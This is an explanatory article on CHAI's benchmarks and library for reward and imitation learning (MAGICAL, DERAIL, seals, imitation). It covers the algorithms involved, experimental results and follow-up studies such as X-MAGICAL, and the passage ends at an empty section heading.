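# CHAI's tools for testing reward and imitation learning: MAGICAL, DERAIL, seals and imitation

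## What reward and imitation learning are, and why they needed their own tests

Reward learning and imitation learning are two families of machine-learning methods that train a system on data from people. They address a difficulty in ordinary reinforcement learning, which requires somebody to write a reward function. This is the rule that gives an agent a number, called the reward, after each action, and the agent adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Writing the rule is easy for chess or Go, where the rules of the game settle who won, but nobody knows how to write it for many other tasks. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that even inserting a peg into a hole from camera images needs a non-trivial reward function, and that tasks involving people usually need a far more complex one. Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020),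 in *DERAIL*, add that a designer cannot fully anticipate what users will want, let alone specify it as a procedure.

So the goal has to come from people in some other form. They can demonstrate the task, or compare two attempts and say which is better. Reward learning infers a reward function from data like this, then uses it to train a policy, the rule an agent uses to choose its actions. Imitation learning uses demonstrations to train an agent, and the term, used broadly, includes methods that infer a reward along the way.

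Between 2019 and 2022, researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at UC Berkeley, worked with outside collaborators to build four tools for reward and imitation learning. MAGICAL is a benchmark that checks whether a learner still does what the demonstrator intended when the setting changes. DERAIL is a set of very small tasks that each expose one fault. The seals package contains the DERAIL tasks and versions of standard benchmarks modified so that they no longer leak information about the reward. The imitation library provides tested implementations of the main algorithms.

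### The decision problem

Nearly all of this work describes a task as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state $s$, the agent takes an action $a$, and the world moves to a next state $s'$ with a probability that depends only on $s$ and $a$. A reward function $r$ gives a number for each step. The process also fixes where episodes start, how many steps they can last (the horizon $T$), and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and running it produces a trajectory $\tau$, a sequence of states and actions. Reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return:

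$$G(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\, r(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

Learning from people keeps everything in this picture except $r$, and puts human data in its place.

### Copying the demonstrator's actions

Behavioural cloning (BC) does without a reward altogether. It takes a set $\mathcal{D}$ of state-action pairs recorded from a demonstrator and fits a policy to them by supervised learning, minimising the log loss

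$$L(\pi)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \pi(a\mid s)\right]$$

This makes the demonstrator's recorded actions as probable as possible. The output is a policy, and training needs no contact with the environment.

The policy learned only from states the expert visited, but when it runs on its own, its actions decide which states come next. *A Survey of Imitation Learning* (Zare, Kebria and colleagues, 2023) describes the resulting covariate shift, in which the agent drifts into states the expert never visited and has no data on how to get back. Small errors then compound.

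DAgger, which Stéphane Ross and colleagues published in 2011, deals with this by keeping the expert on hand. The current policy acts, the expert supplies the right action $a_E(s)$ for the states it reached, and those pairs join the dataset:

$$\mathcal{D}\leftarrow\mathcal{D}\cup\{(s,\,a_E(s)) : s \text{ visited by } \pi\}$$

Supervised learning on the larger dataset then gives the next policy. Zare and colleagues write that frequent queries put a heavy mental load on the expert, and that the labels come back late or wrong.

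### Inferring a reward from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) takes demonstrations and infers a reward function under which they are near-optimal. Reinforcement learning then uses that reward to train a policy. Because a reward describes the task rather than the motions, it could in principle still apply when the setting changes. But demonstrations do not determine a unique reward function, since infinitely many reward functions make the same policy optimal. Some differences between them are harmless. For example, doubling every reward does not change the best policy. Other differences do change it, though perhaps only in states that the demonstrator never entered.

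Maximum entropy IRL, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, chooses among the candidates with a probabilistic model of the demonstrator. Writing $R(\tau)$ for the total reward of a trajectory, the model is

$$p(\tau)\propto \exp R(\tau)$$

Bad trajectories are less likely than good ones but still possible, which allows for human mistakes. The learner adjusts the reward to maximize the probability of the recorded demonstrations.

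The formula can make bad predictions when outcomes depend on chance, because it treats the demonstrator as able to choose random outcomes as well as actions. In an example from Gleave and Toyer, a safe two-step route leads to a goal worth 1, while a shortcut reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends in a state worth −100. A sensible demonstrator would avoid the shortcut. But the model applies a penalty of only $\log 2$, about 0.69, for assuming the lucky outcome, so if the discounting is steep enough, it predicts that the demonstrator will take the shortcut.

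Ziebart's correction, from 2010, is maximum causal entropy IRL. It looks for the most random policy that still matches the demonstrator's average behaviour, and it measures randomness only in the choice of actions, leaving out the randomness of the world. "Causal" means that each action depends on past states alone and never on what happens later, as *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026), a recent work built on the same principle, spells out. The resulting policy comes from a softened version of the usual planning equations:

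$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[V(s')\right],\qquad V(s)=\log\sum_{a}\exp Q(s,a),\qquad \pi(a\mid s)=\exp\left(Q(s,a)-V(s)\right)$$

Taking the expectation over $s'$ fixes this. An action's value now averages its good and bad outcomes, so the −100 counts in proportion to its likelihood. In a deterministic environment, each action has only one outcome, so the two methods agree.

Solving these equations exactly requires a known model of the environment and a table of its states, so it can't be done for most robots. The adversarial methods don't need either one.

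Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) comes from Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, who asked why anyone should bother to learn a reward if the aim is only to act like the expert. GAIL trains two networks against each other. One is a policy. The other is a discriminator $D(s,a)$, which estimates the probability that a state-action pair came from the expert and not from the policy. (Ho and Ermon's paper and the MAGICAL paper label $D$ the other way round, as the probability that the pair came from the learner.) The discriminator maximises

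$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\left[\log D(s,a)\right]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log\left(1-D(s,a)\right)\right]$$

while a reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on the reward $-\log(1-D(s,a))$, sometimes with a bonus for randomness. The policy therefore earns more for behaviour that the discriminator takes for the expert's. The two updates alternate, and at the ideal end point the policy visits states and actions in the same proportions as the expert.

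What GAIL produces is a policy. It has a reward signal during training, but that signal is of little use afterwards: once policy and expert match, $D$ equals one half everywhere and says nothing about which states are good. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made this point and built a relative of GAIL, called AIRL, from which a reward can be read out. They gave the discriminator a fixed form:

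$$D(s,a,s')=\frac{\exp f(s,a,s')}{\exp f(s,a,s')+\pi(a\mid s)},\qquad f(s,a,s')=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s)$$

Here $g$ is the reward term and the rest is a shaping term. Shaping, an old technique in reinforcement learning, gives the agent a bonus for entering a promising state and takes it back when the agent leaves, so the best policy stays the same. As a result, IRL cannot distinguish the true reward from a shaped one using demonstrations alone. A shaped reward can also reflect the dynamics of the training environment, in which case it misleads the agent when those dynamics change. In AIRL, the function $h$ is meant to absorb the shaping and leave $g$ free of it.

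Fu and colleagues' proof that $g$ recovers the true reward up to a constant applies only if the world is deterministic, the true reward depends on the state alone, and the transitions satisfy a "decomposability" condition. This condition roughly requires that a chain of states connect every state to every other, with each neighbouring pair in the chain reachable in one step from a shared predecessor. A grid on which the agent must move at every step fails the condition because its squares fall into two unconnected groups, like the colours of a chessboard. Adding a "stay" action connects them. Fu and colleagues state that their test environments meet the condition, but Gleave and Toyer could not determine whether the standard benchmarks do.

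### Learning from comparisons

Some behaviour is hard to demonstrate. A person cannot easily show a many-jointed robot how to do a backflip, but can recognise one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, use that asymmetry. Their method, DRLHP, shows a person two clips of the agent's behaviour, each a second or two long, and asks which is better. A reward model $\hat r$ predicts the answer from the summed rewards of the two segments $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$:

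$$P(\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2)=\frac{\exp\sum_t \hat r(s^1_t,a^1_t)}{\exp\sum_t \hat r(s^1_t,a^1_t)+\exp\sum_t \hat r(s^2_t,a^2_t)}$$

This works like Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives a probability of winning. Three processes run at the same time: the policy trains on the current reward model, the system picks pairs of clips of the policy's behaviour and sends them to the person, and supervised learning refits the reward model to all the answers so far. The method produces both a reward function and a policy. In the original experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and about an hour of feedback was enough to train the backflip.

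### Why learn an objective at all

The engineering motive for reward and imitation learning is that rewards are hard to write. *The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation* (Toyer, Shah and colleagues, 2020) also gives a motive from AI safety, usually called value learning. This motive comes from Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who argued in 2016 that AI systems should infer their objectives from human behaviour and not treat them as fixed. A fixed objective does harm when it is easy to measure but wrong. Toyer and colleagues' example is an executive who chases quarterly profit when shareholders want long-term profit. A system that learns its objective from people's behaviour may avoid this, and a more robust imitator may serve its designers' goals better.

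They also point out that an imitator cannot ask what an ambiguous demonstration meant, whereas an agent in an assistance game can. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined this game, under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, as one in which a human and a robot both work to maximise the human's reward function. Christiano and colleagues describe DRLHP as an instance of the game in which the human may only state preferences. DAgger also queries a person, but only about what to do in a given state, not why. The methods therefore differ in how much ambiguity they can resolve during training. Plain imitation from a fixed set of demonstrations has the least information about intent and must infer it from those demonstrations, so a test should show whether it inferred correctly.

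### Why the usual tests misled

The usual tests mostly could not reveal whether a learner had picked up a goal. Researchers borrowed them from reinforcement learning, above all the simulated robots in OpenAI Gym, a standard collection of environments. To evaluate GAIL, for example, Ho and Ermon trained expert policies on the tasks' own reward functions, gave each learner some of the experts' trajectories, and then scored the learner in the same task by the same reward. On most of the simulated robots, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of expert performance. On a 3D humanoid it matched the expert, while behavioural cloning never got above 60%. These results are good evidence that GAIL can reproduce behaviour from few demonstrations, but weak evidence about whether any of these learners had picked up a goal.

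Toyer and colleagues point out that starting positions in these tasks vary so little that the learner is in effect tested in the setting where the demonstrations took place. The goal is also often trivial. For most of Gym's simulated robots, it is just to "run forward". A learner can score well by repeating motions, or by relying on features that happen to hold in that one setting. They compare testing this way to training on the test set. In their example, a useful household robot must work out that its owner is deliberately washing a purple cravat separately from white breeches. Watching the robot repeat the same wash would not show whether it had worked this out, but giving it a different load of laundry might.

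The AIRL experiments had already hinted that testing in the training environment can hide differences between methods. Fu and colleagues found AIRL and GAIL about equal on standard tasks, but AIRL did far better when they changed the environment after training, for instance by disabling two legs of a four-legged robot. But each research group was inventing its own alterations, and the goal usually remained "run forward". Benchmarks for generalisation in reinforcement learning could not fill this gap, because they use a reward function that specifies the goal, whereas an imitation learner has to infer the goal from demonstrations. MAGICAL addresses the gap by providing demonstrations in one setting and scoring the learner in several altered ones.

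Code was another source of error, because small implementation details can change the results of these algorithms considerably. Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues (2022) warn in *IMITATION* that a new method can look like an advance because it was compared with a weak implementation of an old one. Their imitation library provides a common set of benchmarked implementations for comparison. It covers BC, DAgger, maximum causal entropy IRL, GAIL, AIRL and DRLHP, plus a simple baseline based on density estimation.

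An algorithm can fail even when its code is good, and large benchmarks make it hard to find out why. They are slow and noisy, and a low score could have many causes. Freire and colleagues modeled DERAIL on software unit tests, which are less realistic than a trial of the whole program but run quickly and help locate the broken part. The seals package addresses a flaw in some benchmarks, where the timing of an episode's end reveals part of the goal.

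### Who built the tools, and when

The imitation library was the first of these tools. CHAI (2019) announced its public release on 5 July 2019 and credited it to Steven Wang, Adam Gleave and Sam Toyer. Its main algorithms were GAIL and AIRL. Wang was the primary developer of the original version, and Toyer wrote early versions of several algorithms. Gleave, Pedro Freire, Wang and Toyer followed with the seals repository in January 2020.

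MAGICAL appeared in November 2020. Toyer wrote it with Rohin Shah, Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who founded CHAI. Freire, Gleave, Toyer and Russell published DERAIL a month later. Freire was at the École Polytechnique in France and did part of the work as an intern at Berkeley.

The paper on the library came out in November 2022, after the code had changed a good deal. Scott Emmons had led its initial move from TensorFlow to PyTorch, a newer machine-learning framework, and Erik Jenner had added the first version of DRLHP. Gleave managed the project and Mohammad Taufeeque ran the benchmarks. The paper's ten authors worked at UC Berkeley, the research organisation FAR AI and ETH Zurich. Toyer is the only person credited on all four tools.

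## MAGICAL: does the learner carry the demonstrator's intent into a changed setting?

MAGICAL (Multitask Assessment of Generalisation in Imitative Control ALgorithms) is a set of eight small tasks in a simulated two-dimensional world. Each task has one fixed starting state for demonstrations and up to seven altered settings for testing. Most settings change a single factor, such as the colour of the blocks, so comparing scores across them gives some idea of what the learner relied on.

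### The world and its tasks

A robot with a gripper moves around a square workspace. It can push and grasp blocks, which come in four shapes and four colours. It can also drive over goal regions, which are coloured rectangles fixed to the floor. At each step the robot takes one of 18 actions, each combining a gripper command, a forward or backward motion and a turn. Toyer and colleagues kept the actions discrete so that people could give demonstrations on an ordinary keyboard. The learner receives the four latest frames as 96×96 pixel images, which together cover about half a second.

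A task consists of a scoring function $S(\tau)$, one demonstration variant and a set of test variants. The scoring function rates a whole trajectory from 0 (doing nothing) to 1 (a perfect demonstrator). The learner never receives this score. A variant specifies how starting states and hidden physical properties (such as friction) vary and how long an episode lasts. All variants of a task have the same episode length, so that an early ending cannot reveal the goal.

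| Task | What the robot must do | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| MoveToCorner | Push one block to the diagonally opposite corner | 80 |
| MoveToRegion | Drive into the goal region and stay there | 40 |
| MatchRegions | Push all blocks of the region's colour, and no others, into it | 120 |
| MakeLine | Arrange all the blocks in a line | 180 |
| FindDupe | Find a duplicate of the block in the region and push it in | 100 |
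| FixColour | Push out the one block whose colour differs from its region's | 60 |
| ClusterColour | Sort the blocks into clusters by colour | 320 |
| ClusterShape | Sort the blocks into clusters by shape | 320 |

Toyer and colleagues had three criteria for these tasks. First, a person should be able to infer the goal from a handful of demonstrations well enough to solve the test variants. They therefore arranged the demonstration scenes to rule out obvious misreadings, such as thinking that colour matters when it does not. Second, the tasks should share skills, such as pushing blocks and telling colours apart, so that a learner could benefit from training on several at once. Third, existing methods should already be able to solve the demonstration variant, so that generalisation would be the main difficulty. The results showed that several tasks did not meet this last criterion.

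The test variants are listed below. Some tasks lack one or two because the change would be meaningless or make the goal ambiguous.

| Variant | What changes | What failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Jitter | Robot and objects shift by up to 5% of the possible range | Severe overfitting, such as a memorised sequence of actions |
| Layout | Robot and objects start in random places | Reliance on where things were |
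| Colour | Objects get new colours | Reliance on irrelevant colours, or blindness to relevant ones |
| Shape | Blocks get new shapes | The same, for shape |
| CountPlus | The number of blocks varies, along with their shape, colour and position | Inability to handle a larger or smaller version of the problem |
| Dynamics | Friction and motor strength vary slightly | Reliance on the exact physics of the demonstrations |
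| All | Every applicable factor varies together | General failure, with no indication of the cause |

CountPlus isolates a single factor less cleanly than the other variants, because a learner that cannot handle new positions will fail it even if it can handle extra blocks.

Most scores depend on where the blocks end up. In MatchRegions, let $\mathcal{T}$ be the blocks of the region's colour, $\mathcal{D}$ the blocks of other colours, and $\mathcal{R}$ the blocks inside the region at the end. The score is

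$$S(\tau)=\frac{|\mathcal{T}\cap\mathcal{R}|}{|\mathcal{T}|}\times\left(1-\frac{|\mathcal{D}\cap\mathcal{R}|}{|\mathcal{R}|}\right)$$

Suppose the scene has three matching blocks, and the robot brings in two of them plus one wrong block. It scores 2/3 × (1 − 1/3), or about 0.44. Other tasks give less credit for partial success. MakeLine gives 0.5 if one block is out of line and nothing if two are. FixColour gives no partial credit, and the clustering tasks give nothing until more than half of the blocks are in the right cluster.

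### The 2020 experiment

Toyer and colleagues recorded 25 demonstrations of each task, deliberately using several strategies, and used 10 of them in each training run. They trained BC and GAIL five times on each task, with different random seeds, and ran every trained policy 100 times on each variant. They also tried apprenticeship learning, an older method that matches the average features of the demonstrator's behaviour, but it scored close to zero on everything except MoveToRegion.

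For each variant, the table gives mean scores over all tasks that have it. It also includes versions of BC and GAIL with one part of the standard set-up changed.

| Method | Demonstration | Jitter | Shape | Colour | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| BC, no image augmentation | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| BC, fixed camera | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.04 |
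| BC, multi-task | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| GAIL | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| GAIL, no image augmentation | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| GAIL, fixed camera | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.03 |
| GAIL, multi-task | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.16 |

Both methods did worst on Layout. Comparing their Layout scores with their demonstration scores slightly exaggerates the drop, because MoveToCorner, one of the easiest tasks, has no Layout variant. Without MoveToCorner, the demonstration scores would be about 0.59 for BC and 0.69 for GAIL, so the drop is still large.

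On MatchRegions, for example, GAIL scored 0.94 in the demonstration setting and 0.92 or 0.93 when the objects shifted slightly, the shapes changed or the physics varied. It scored 0.31 with new colours, 0.21 with a new layout and 0.14 with everything changed. Ignoring shape is correct in this task, but a robot that followed the rule "bring in the blocks that match the region" would also have coped with new colours and layouts.

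The robots' behaviour fits these numbers. In FixColour, the robot drove in much the same forward arc wherever it started. When an object had an unfamiliar colour, robots often froze or moved in the wrong direction. Toyer and colleagues were surprised that colour caused more trouble than shape. But in ClusterShape, where the robot has to sort blocks by shape, changing the shapes cut GAIL's score from 0.44 in the demonstration setting to 0.01. GAIL had probably learned where to push particular blocks, not how to sort them by shape.

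### Three attempts to improve generalisation

Toyer and colleagues also tried image augmentation, randomly shifting and rotating the training images slightly, jittering their colours and adding noise. This helped BC mostly on Jitter, where its mean score rose from 0.37 to 0.56. On Layout it rose only from 0.12 to 0.14. Nearly all of the benefit came from the shifts and rotations, and the colour jitter did little to help BC cope with changed colours. Augmenting the discriminator's images helped GAIL much more. Without it, GAIL often failed to learn even the demonstrated task, and adding it raised the score in the demonstration setting from 0.44 to 0.72.

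The standard camera view follows the robot and turns with it, while the alternative is a fixed view of the whole workspace. In MoveToRegion, GAIL scored 0.71 on Layout with the robot-centred view and 0.08 with the fixed view. Toyer and colleagues saw that with the robot-centred view, the robot turned until the region was straight ahead, then drove forward, which works wherever the region is. With the fixed view, it often spun in place or got stuck in a corner.

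But the order reversed on Colour, where the robot-centred view scored 0.40 and the fixed view scored 0.95. A plausible explanation is that a robot has to recognise the coloured patch to steer towards it, but not to repeat a memorised route. If so, the higher score doesn't show that the robot with the fixed view learned the goal better. Averaging the two variants would have hidden this reversal.

For multi-task training, Toyer and colleagues shared most of the network across the eight tasks, hoping that a wider range of colours and scenes would help. It helped BC a little on FixColour, but usually it made no difference or made results worse. Even in the demonstration setting, GAIL's score on MatchRegions fell from 0.94 to 0.19. They suggest that the shared network may have used colour to identify the task, which would explain why BC's Colour scores also fell.

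### Is a low score evidence of a missed goal?

There are three problems with concluding from these scores that BC and GAIL did not learn what the demonstrator wanted.

BC and GAIL could barely do some of the tasks even in the demonstration setting. BC scored 0.16 on ClusterColour and 0.35 on ClusterShape, and GAIL scored 0.12 and 0.44. MakeLine was also weak, at 0.48 for BC and 0.33 for GAIL. These three tasks pull down every mean in the table, and failure on a test variant is uninformative if the learner also fails in the demonstration setting. But GAIL's scores still drop sharply on some variants when these tasks are excluded. On the other five tasks, it scored at least 0.94 in the demonstration setting, with a mean of 0.98. Its mean on those tasks was 0.95 on Shape, but only 0.39 on Colour and 0.34 on Layout, which four of the five tasks have.

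The second problem is that demonstrations from one starting state fit many goals. If a block moves from the bottom right to the top left, the goal might be the top left corner or whichever corner is opposite the block's start. Toyer and colleagues left Layout out of MoveToCorner for this reason. For the other tasks, they judged that a human observer would understand the goal, though they report no trial with people who had watched only the demonstrations. Such an observer knows a great deal about objects and about what people tend to want. For comparison, Toyer and colleagues cite a finding that 14-month-old infants imitate actions on objects even when the colour, the shape or the room changes. A network that starts from random weights has none of this background, so MAGICAL partly measures whether a learner has the right assumptions, which ten demonstrations cannot supply. Toyer and colleagues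 expected that solving the benchmark would need other sources of information about the goal.

The third problem matters most for reward learning. The experiment scored finished policies, and a policy can fail in a new layout either because it has the wrong goal or because it was never trained to steer from there. One way to separate the two is to learn a reward from the demonstrations, train a new policy on that reward inside the test variant, and see whether it does the right thing. MAGICAL's design allows this test, but the 2020 experiment did not include it. The experiment also lacked a policy trained on the true score in the demonstration setting alone, which would have shown how much of the Layout failure comes from lack of training.

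The results establish that these policies depended heavily on position and colour, but they are much weaker evidence about what goal, if any, the learners had inferred. They are also a poor guide to newer robot policies that start from large pretrained models, because the policies tested were small convolutional networks trained from scratch on ten demonstrations.

### Would better visual features help?

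A learner that relies on the wrong features of an image might do better if it is taught better features first. Chen, Toyer and colleagues (2022) tested this in *An Empirical Investigation of Representation Learning for Imitation* with five representation-learning methods. These methods train a network on a side task that needs no reward, such as reconstructing an image, predicting the next frame, or recognising two altered copies of the same picture. The study, known as EIRLI, covered three tasks from MAGICAL, four from the video-game collection Procgen and three from the DeepMind Control Suite of simulated bodies. For the MAGICAL tasks, the learner had five demonstrations, and the side task could also use 150,000 steps of random behaviour.

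None of the five methods consistently beat BC with well-tuned image augmentation. Adding or removing augmentation usually made more difference than adding representation learning. On MatchRegions, pretraining raised BC's score on the Colour variant from 0.53 to between 0.66 and 0.71, but its Layout score stayed at about 0.05. The overall mean did not improve, because scores in the demonstration setting and on Dynamics fell. On MoveToRegion, Colour rose from 0.54 to nearly perfect, while Layout fell from 0.64 to around 0.5 or below. The choice of camera had produced the same trade-off between colour and position for GAIL.

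Chen and colleagues suggested that this was because a method that captures the most visible differences between images may discard the details a policy needs. Large visual differences are useful in ordinary image recognition, where a plane against the sky looks nothing like a deer in a wood. In MAGICAL, however, the right action can switch from left to right when the robot's heading changes by a few degrees, which hardly alters the picture. They guessed that rewards might depend on coarser features, such as whether the robot overlaps a goal region, so reward learning might benefit more from pretraining. Pretraining did little for GAIL's discriminator, but they left the question open because the discriminator need not end up as a valid reward.

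### X-MAGICAL: a new body in place of a new scene

*XIRL* (Zakka, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) introduced X-MAGICAL, a benchmark built on MAGICAL that tests learned rewards in the way the 2020 experiment did not. It changes the robot's body, whereas MAGICAL changes the scene. The task is to sweep three pieces of debris into a zone. The robot can be a short, medium or long stick, or a round body with a two-armed gripper. These bodies need different strategies, because a long stick can sweep up everything at once and takes 48 steps on average, while the gripper often moves one piece at a time and takes 111. Copying actions from one body to another would therefore be useless, so the learner has to carry over some idea of the goal.

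Their method, XIRL, learns a reward from videos without any record of the actions. An encoder $\phi$ turns each frame into a vector. Training picks frame $t$ in one video, finds its closest match in a second video, and then looks for the closest match to that back in the first. If the vectors reflect progress on the task, the round trip ends near where it began. The loss is $(\mu-t)^2$, where $\mu$ is the expected frame at the end of the trip. The reward for a state is then its closeness to the goal:

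$$r(s)=-\frac{1}{\kappa}\,\lVert\phi(s)-g\rVert^2$$

where $g$ is the average vector of the videos' final frames and $\kappa$ is a scaling constant.

Zakka and colleagues learned this reward from three bodies and used it to train the fourth by reinforcement learning, repeating this for each body in turn. XIRL beat the other learned rewards they tried. In some cases, the new body learned faster with XIRL than with the task's true reward, which arrives only at the end of an episode. This test gives better evidence of a transferable goal than a policy score does, because the new body gets to practise. It is also easier in some respects, since the training set had about a thousand demonstrations per body, the scene always looked the same apart from the robot and the positions of the debris, and the policy received the coordinates of the objects directly.

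Kumar, Zamora and colleagues (2022), in *Graph Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Videos*, restored some of the visual variation by making a version of X-MAGICAL that also randomises how things look. They learned rewards from three bodies in the plain version, then trained the fourth body in the varied one. XIRL's success rate there was 0.35 for the gripper and 0.56 for the long stick. Their method, GraphIRL, reached 0.58 and 0.99. It replaces each image with the positions of the objects and the distances between them, then aligns the videos much as XIRL does.

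With this design, GraphIRL's reward model never receives texture or colour, so changes in them don't affect it. In simulation, it took object positions directly from the simulator. The approach would fail on a task such as MatchRegions, where colour determines which blocks belong in the region, unless someone added colour to the description. On tasks that depend only on position, it also worked well outside the simulator. On a real robot arm, with 15 trials per task, GraphIRL succeeded in 60% of pushing trials, compared with 27% for XIRL and 47% for a hand-designed reward.

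These experiments all assumed good demonstrations. In *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations*, Mattson, Aribandi and Brown (2024) made X-MAGICAL videos in which the robot moved anywhere from none to all of the blocks into the goal zone. A medium stick trained on XIRL's reward from these videos could not bring even one block near the zone. The likely cause is XIRL's alignment step, which treats the end of every video as the same stage of the task, so failures come to look like successes.

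Two kinds of feedback recovered much of the loss. One was 5,000 comparisons between videos, used as in DRLHP. The other was ratings of 600 videos, after which XIRL aligned only videos with similar ratings. In both cases, a program that knew the true reward stood in for the human, so real people would probably do worse.

Mattson and colleagues also tested how well each learned reward ranked pairs of unseen videos. XIRL's reward from mixed videos ranked 75% of pairs correctly and the reward from rated videos ranked 71%, yet the reward from rated videos trained a far better policy. This is a problem for anyone who wants to judge a reward without training a policy on it, because a reward can rank most behaviour correctly and still be wrong in the few states that a learning agent ends up exploiting.

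The X-MAGICAL tasks described so far concern only an end state, but people often care about how a robot gets there. *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (Tian, Wu and colleagues, 2024) added two tasks that test this. In one, the robot must keep itself and the object out of a forbidden zone on the way to the goal. In the other, it must push the objects as a group rather than one at a time. A reward based on progress, like XIRL's, gave high scores to videos in which the robot advanced towards the goal but ignored these requirements.

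Their method, RAPL, uses the feedback to train the visual features. A person ranks sets of three videos, and training adjusts an image encoder until the distances between videos agree with the rankings. The reward then measures how closely the robot's behaviour matches a preferred video. With 150 simulated rankings, the resulting policies succeeded about 80% of the time on the forbidden-zone task and 60% on the grouping task, about as often as policies trained on the true reward. RAPL also worked when the robot's body changed. Using features learned from short-stick videos, a medium stick learned to group objects with about 80% success. This was better than the short stick itself, whose size makes the task harder.

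This conflicts with the results of Mattson and colleagues, who tried an adapted version of the same three-video idea on their mixed-quality data and got poor policies. They used a simpler measure of distance between videos and could not tell whether that or the data caused the poor results.

Tian and colleagues then tested real robots with human feedback, collecting 20 rankings for each of three tasks. They trained a reward on the rankings and used it to label 200 further comparisons for fine-tuning an existing policy. The share of trials in which the robot behaved as the user wanted rose from 0.2 to 0.8 for picking up a cup by its handle, from 0.4 to 0.7 for lifting a bag of crisps by its edge, and from 0.2 to 0.5 for placing a fork in a bowl. Each figure comes from only 15 arrangements of the objects, so small differences between methods mean little, but the gains over the original policies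 are large.

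## DERAIL and seals: small tests for single faults, and benchmarks without leaked reward

DERAIL's tests are much narrower than MAGICAL's. Each of the ten tasks targets a single fault or skill, like the software unit tests that inspired them. The tasks are small enough that a reader can often work out the correct behaviour by hand.

Freire and colleagues designed the tasks by three rules. Isolation means that each task tests one thing, such as tolerance of noise or the absence of a known bug. Parsimony means that each task is as simple as possible, so that it works with many algorithms and researchers can repeat it enough times to average out luck. Coverage means that the suite tests a wide range of abilities. Coverage is the hardest rule to check because Freire and colleagues chose the tasks from their own experience and from published accounts of design flaws, which would leave out any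 fault that nobody had noticed.

| Task | What the agent does | What the task isolates |
|---|---|---|
| RiskyPath | Takes a safe route to a goal, or a shortcut that ends in disaster half the time | Handling of chance outcomes |
| EarlyTerm+ | Moves between two states for +1 a step, or leaves and ends the episode | Bias towards ending episodes |
| EarlyTerm− | The same, for −1 a step | Bias towards prolonging episodes |
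| NoisyObs | Walks from a corner of a 5×5 grid to the centre, observing its two coordinates and 20 random numbers | Picking out the relevant inputs |
| Branching | Makes ten correct choices in a row, with a reward only at the end | Exploration |
| Parabola | Moves sideways at a constant speed and adjusts its height to follow a random parabola | Continuous actions |
| LargestSum | Decides which half of a list of 50 numbers has the larger sum | High-dimensional inputs |
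| InitShift | Chooses a branch of a small tree, starting from a different place than the expert did | A changed starting state |
| ProcGoal | Walks to a random goal ten squares away in a large grid | Generalising to unseen positions |
| Sort | Sorts four random numbers by swapping pairs | Learning a rule that compares elements |

(The paper's appendix misprints RiskyPath's transitions and the sign of Parabola's reward. The main text has them right.)

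Freire and colleagues ran six kinds of algorithm on these tasks: maximum entropy IRL, maximum causal entropy IRL, BC, GAIL, AIRL and DRLHP. They trained each one with 15 random seeds for 500,000 steps per run and left most settings at their defaults. An optimal policy supplied the demonstrations, and a program with access to the true reward answered DRLHP's queries. The algorithms that learn from demonstrations received as many expert steps as training steps, so a shortage of data does not explain their failures. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the expert gets 1.

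### RiskyPath and InitShift

RiskyPath has the same layout as the shortcut example that Gleave and Toyer later used to explain maximum entropy IRL. An episode lasts five steps, and the agent gets 1 point for each step it spends at the goal. The shortcut can gain only one extra point because it reaches the goal just one step sooner, while the agent loses 100 points for each step in the bad outcome.

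Maximum entropy IRL weights each trajectory by its chance of happening, multiplied by the exponential of its total reward. Comparing a lucky shortcut with a direct safe trip gives

$$\frac{p(\text{lucky shortcut})}{p(\text{safe trip})}=\tfrac{1}{2}\times e^{1}\approx 1.36$$

So even with the true reward, the model predicts lucky shortcuts more often than safe trips. Disastrous trips get almost no weight, because the exponential of such a large penalty is almost zero. The demonstrations contain only safe trips, so the learner has to distort the reward to account for them. Maximum entropy IRL did poorly on the task, while maximum causal entropy IRL did well. The other algorithms avoided the problem. Freire and colleagues say this is because those algorithms consider state-action pairs one at a time and not whole trajectories.

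InitShift poses a problem that no algorithm can solve on its own. The environment is a tree with a root, two branches and four leaves, worth +1, −1, −1 and +2 from left to right. The expert starts at the root and goes right twice to collect the +2. The learner starts on the left branch, where it can reach only the +1 or the −1, and the demonstrations give no information about which to choose. A human observer couldn't work it out either, whereas in MAGICAL they could at least guess the goal from what people usually want.

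Some learners did worse than guessing. The expert always went right, so rewards learned from state-action pairs favoured going right everywhere, which leads to the −1. Methods whose reward depended only on the state scored close to random. Only DRLHP solved the task, and it did so easily, because it learns from comparisons of trajectories that the learner itself has produced. A comparison between the two leaves the learner can reach is enough to identify the better one. This advantage comes from the kind of data, so the result is not a ranking of the algorithms.

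### What else the benchmark found

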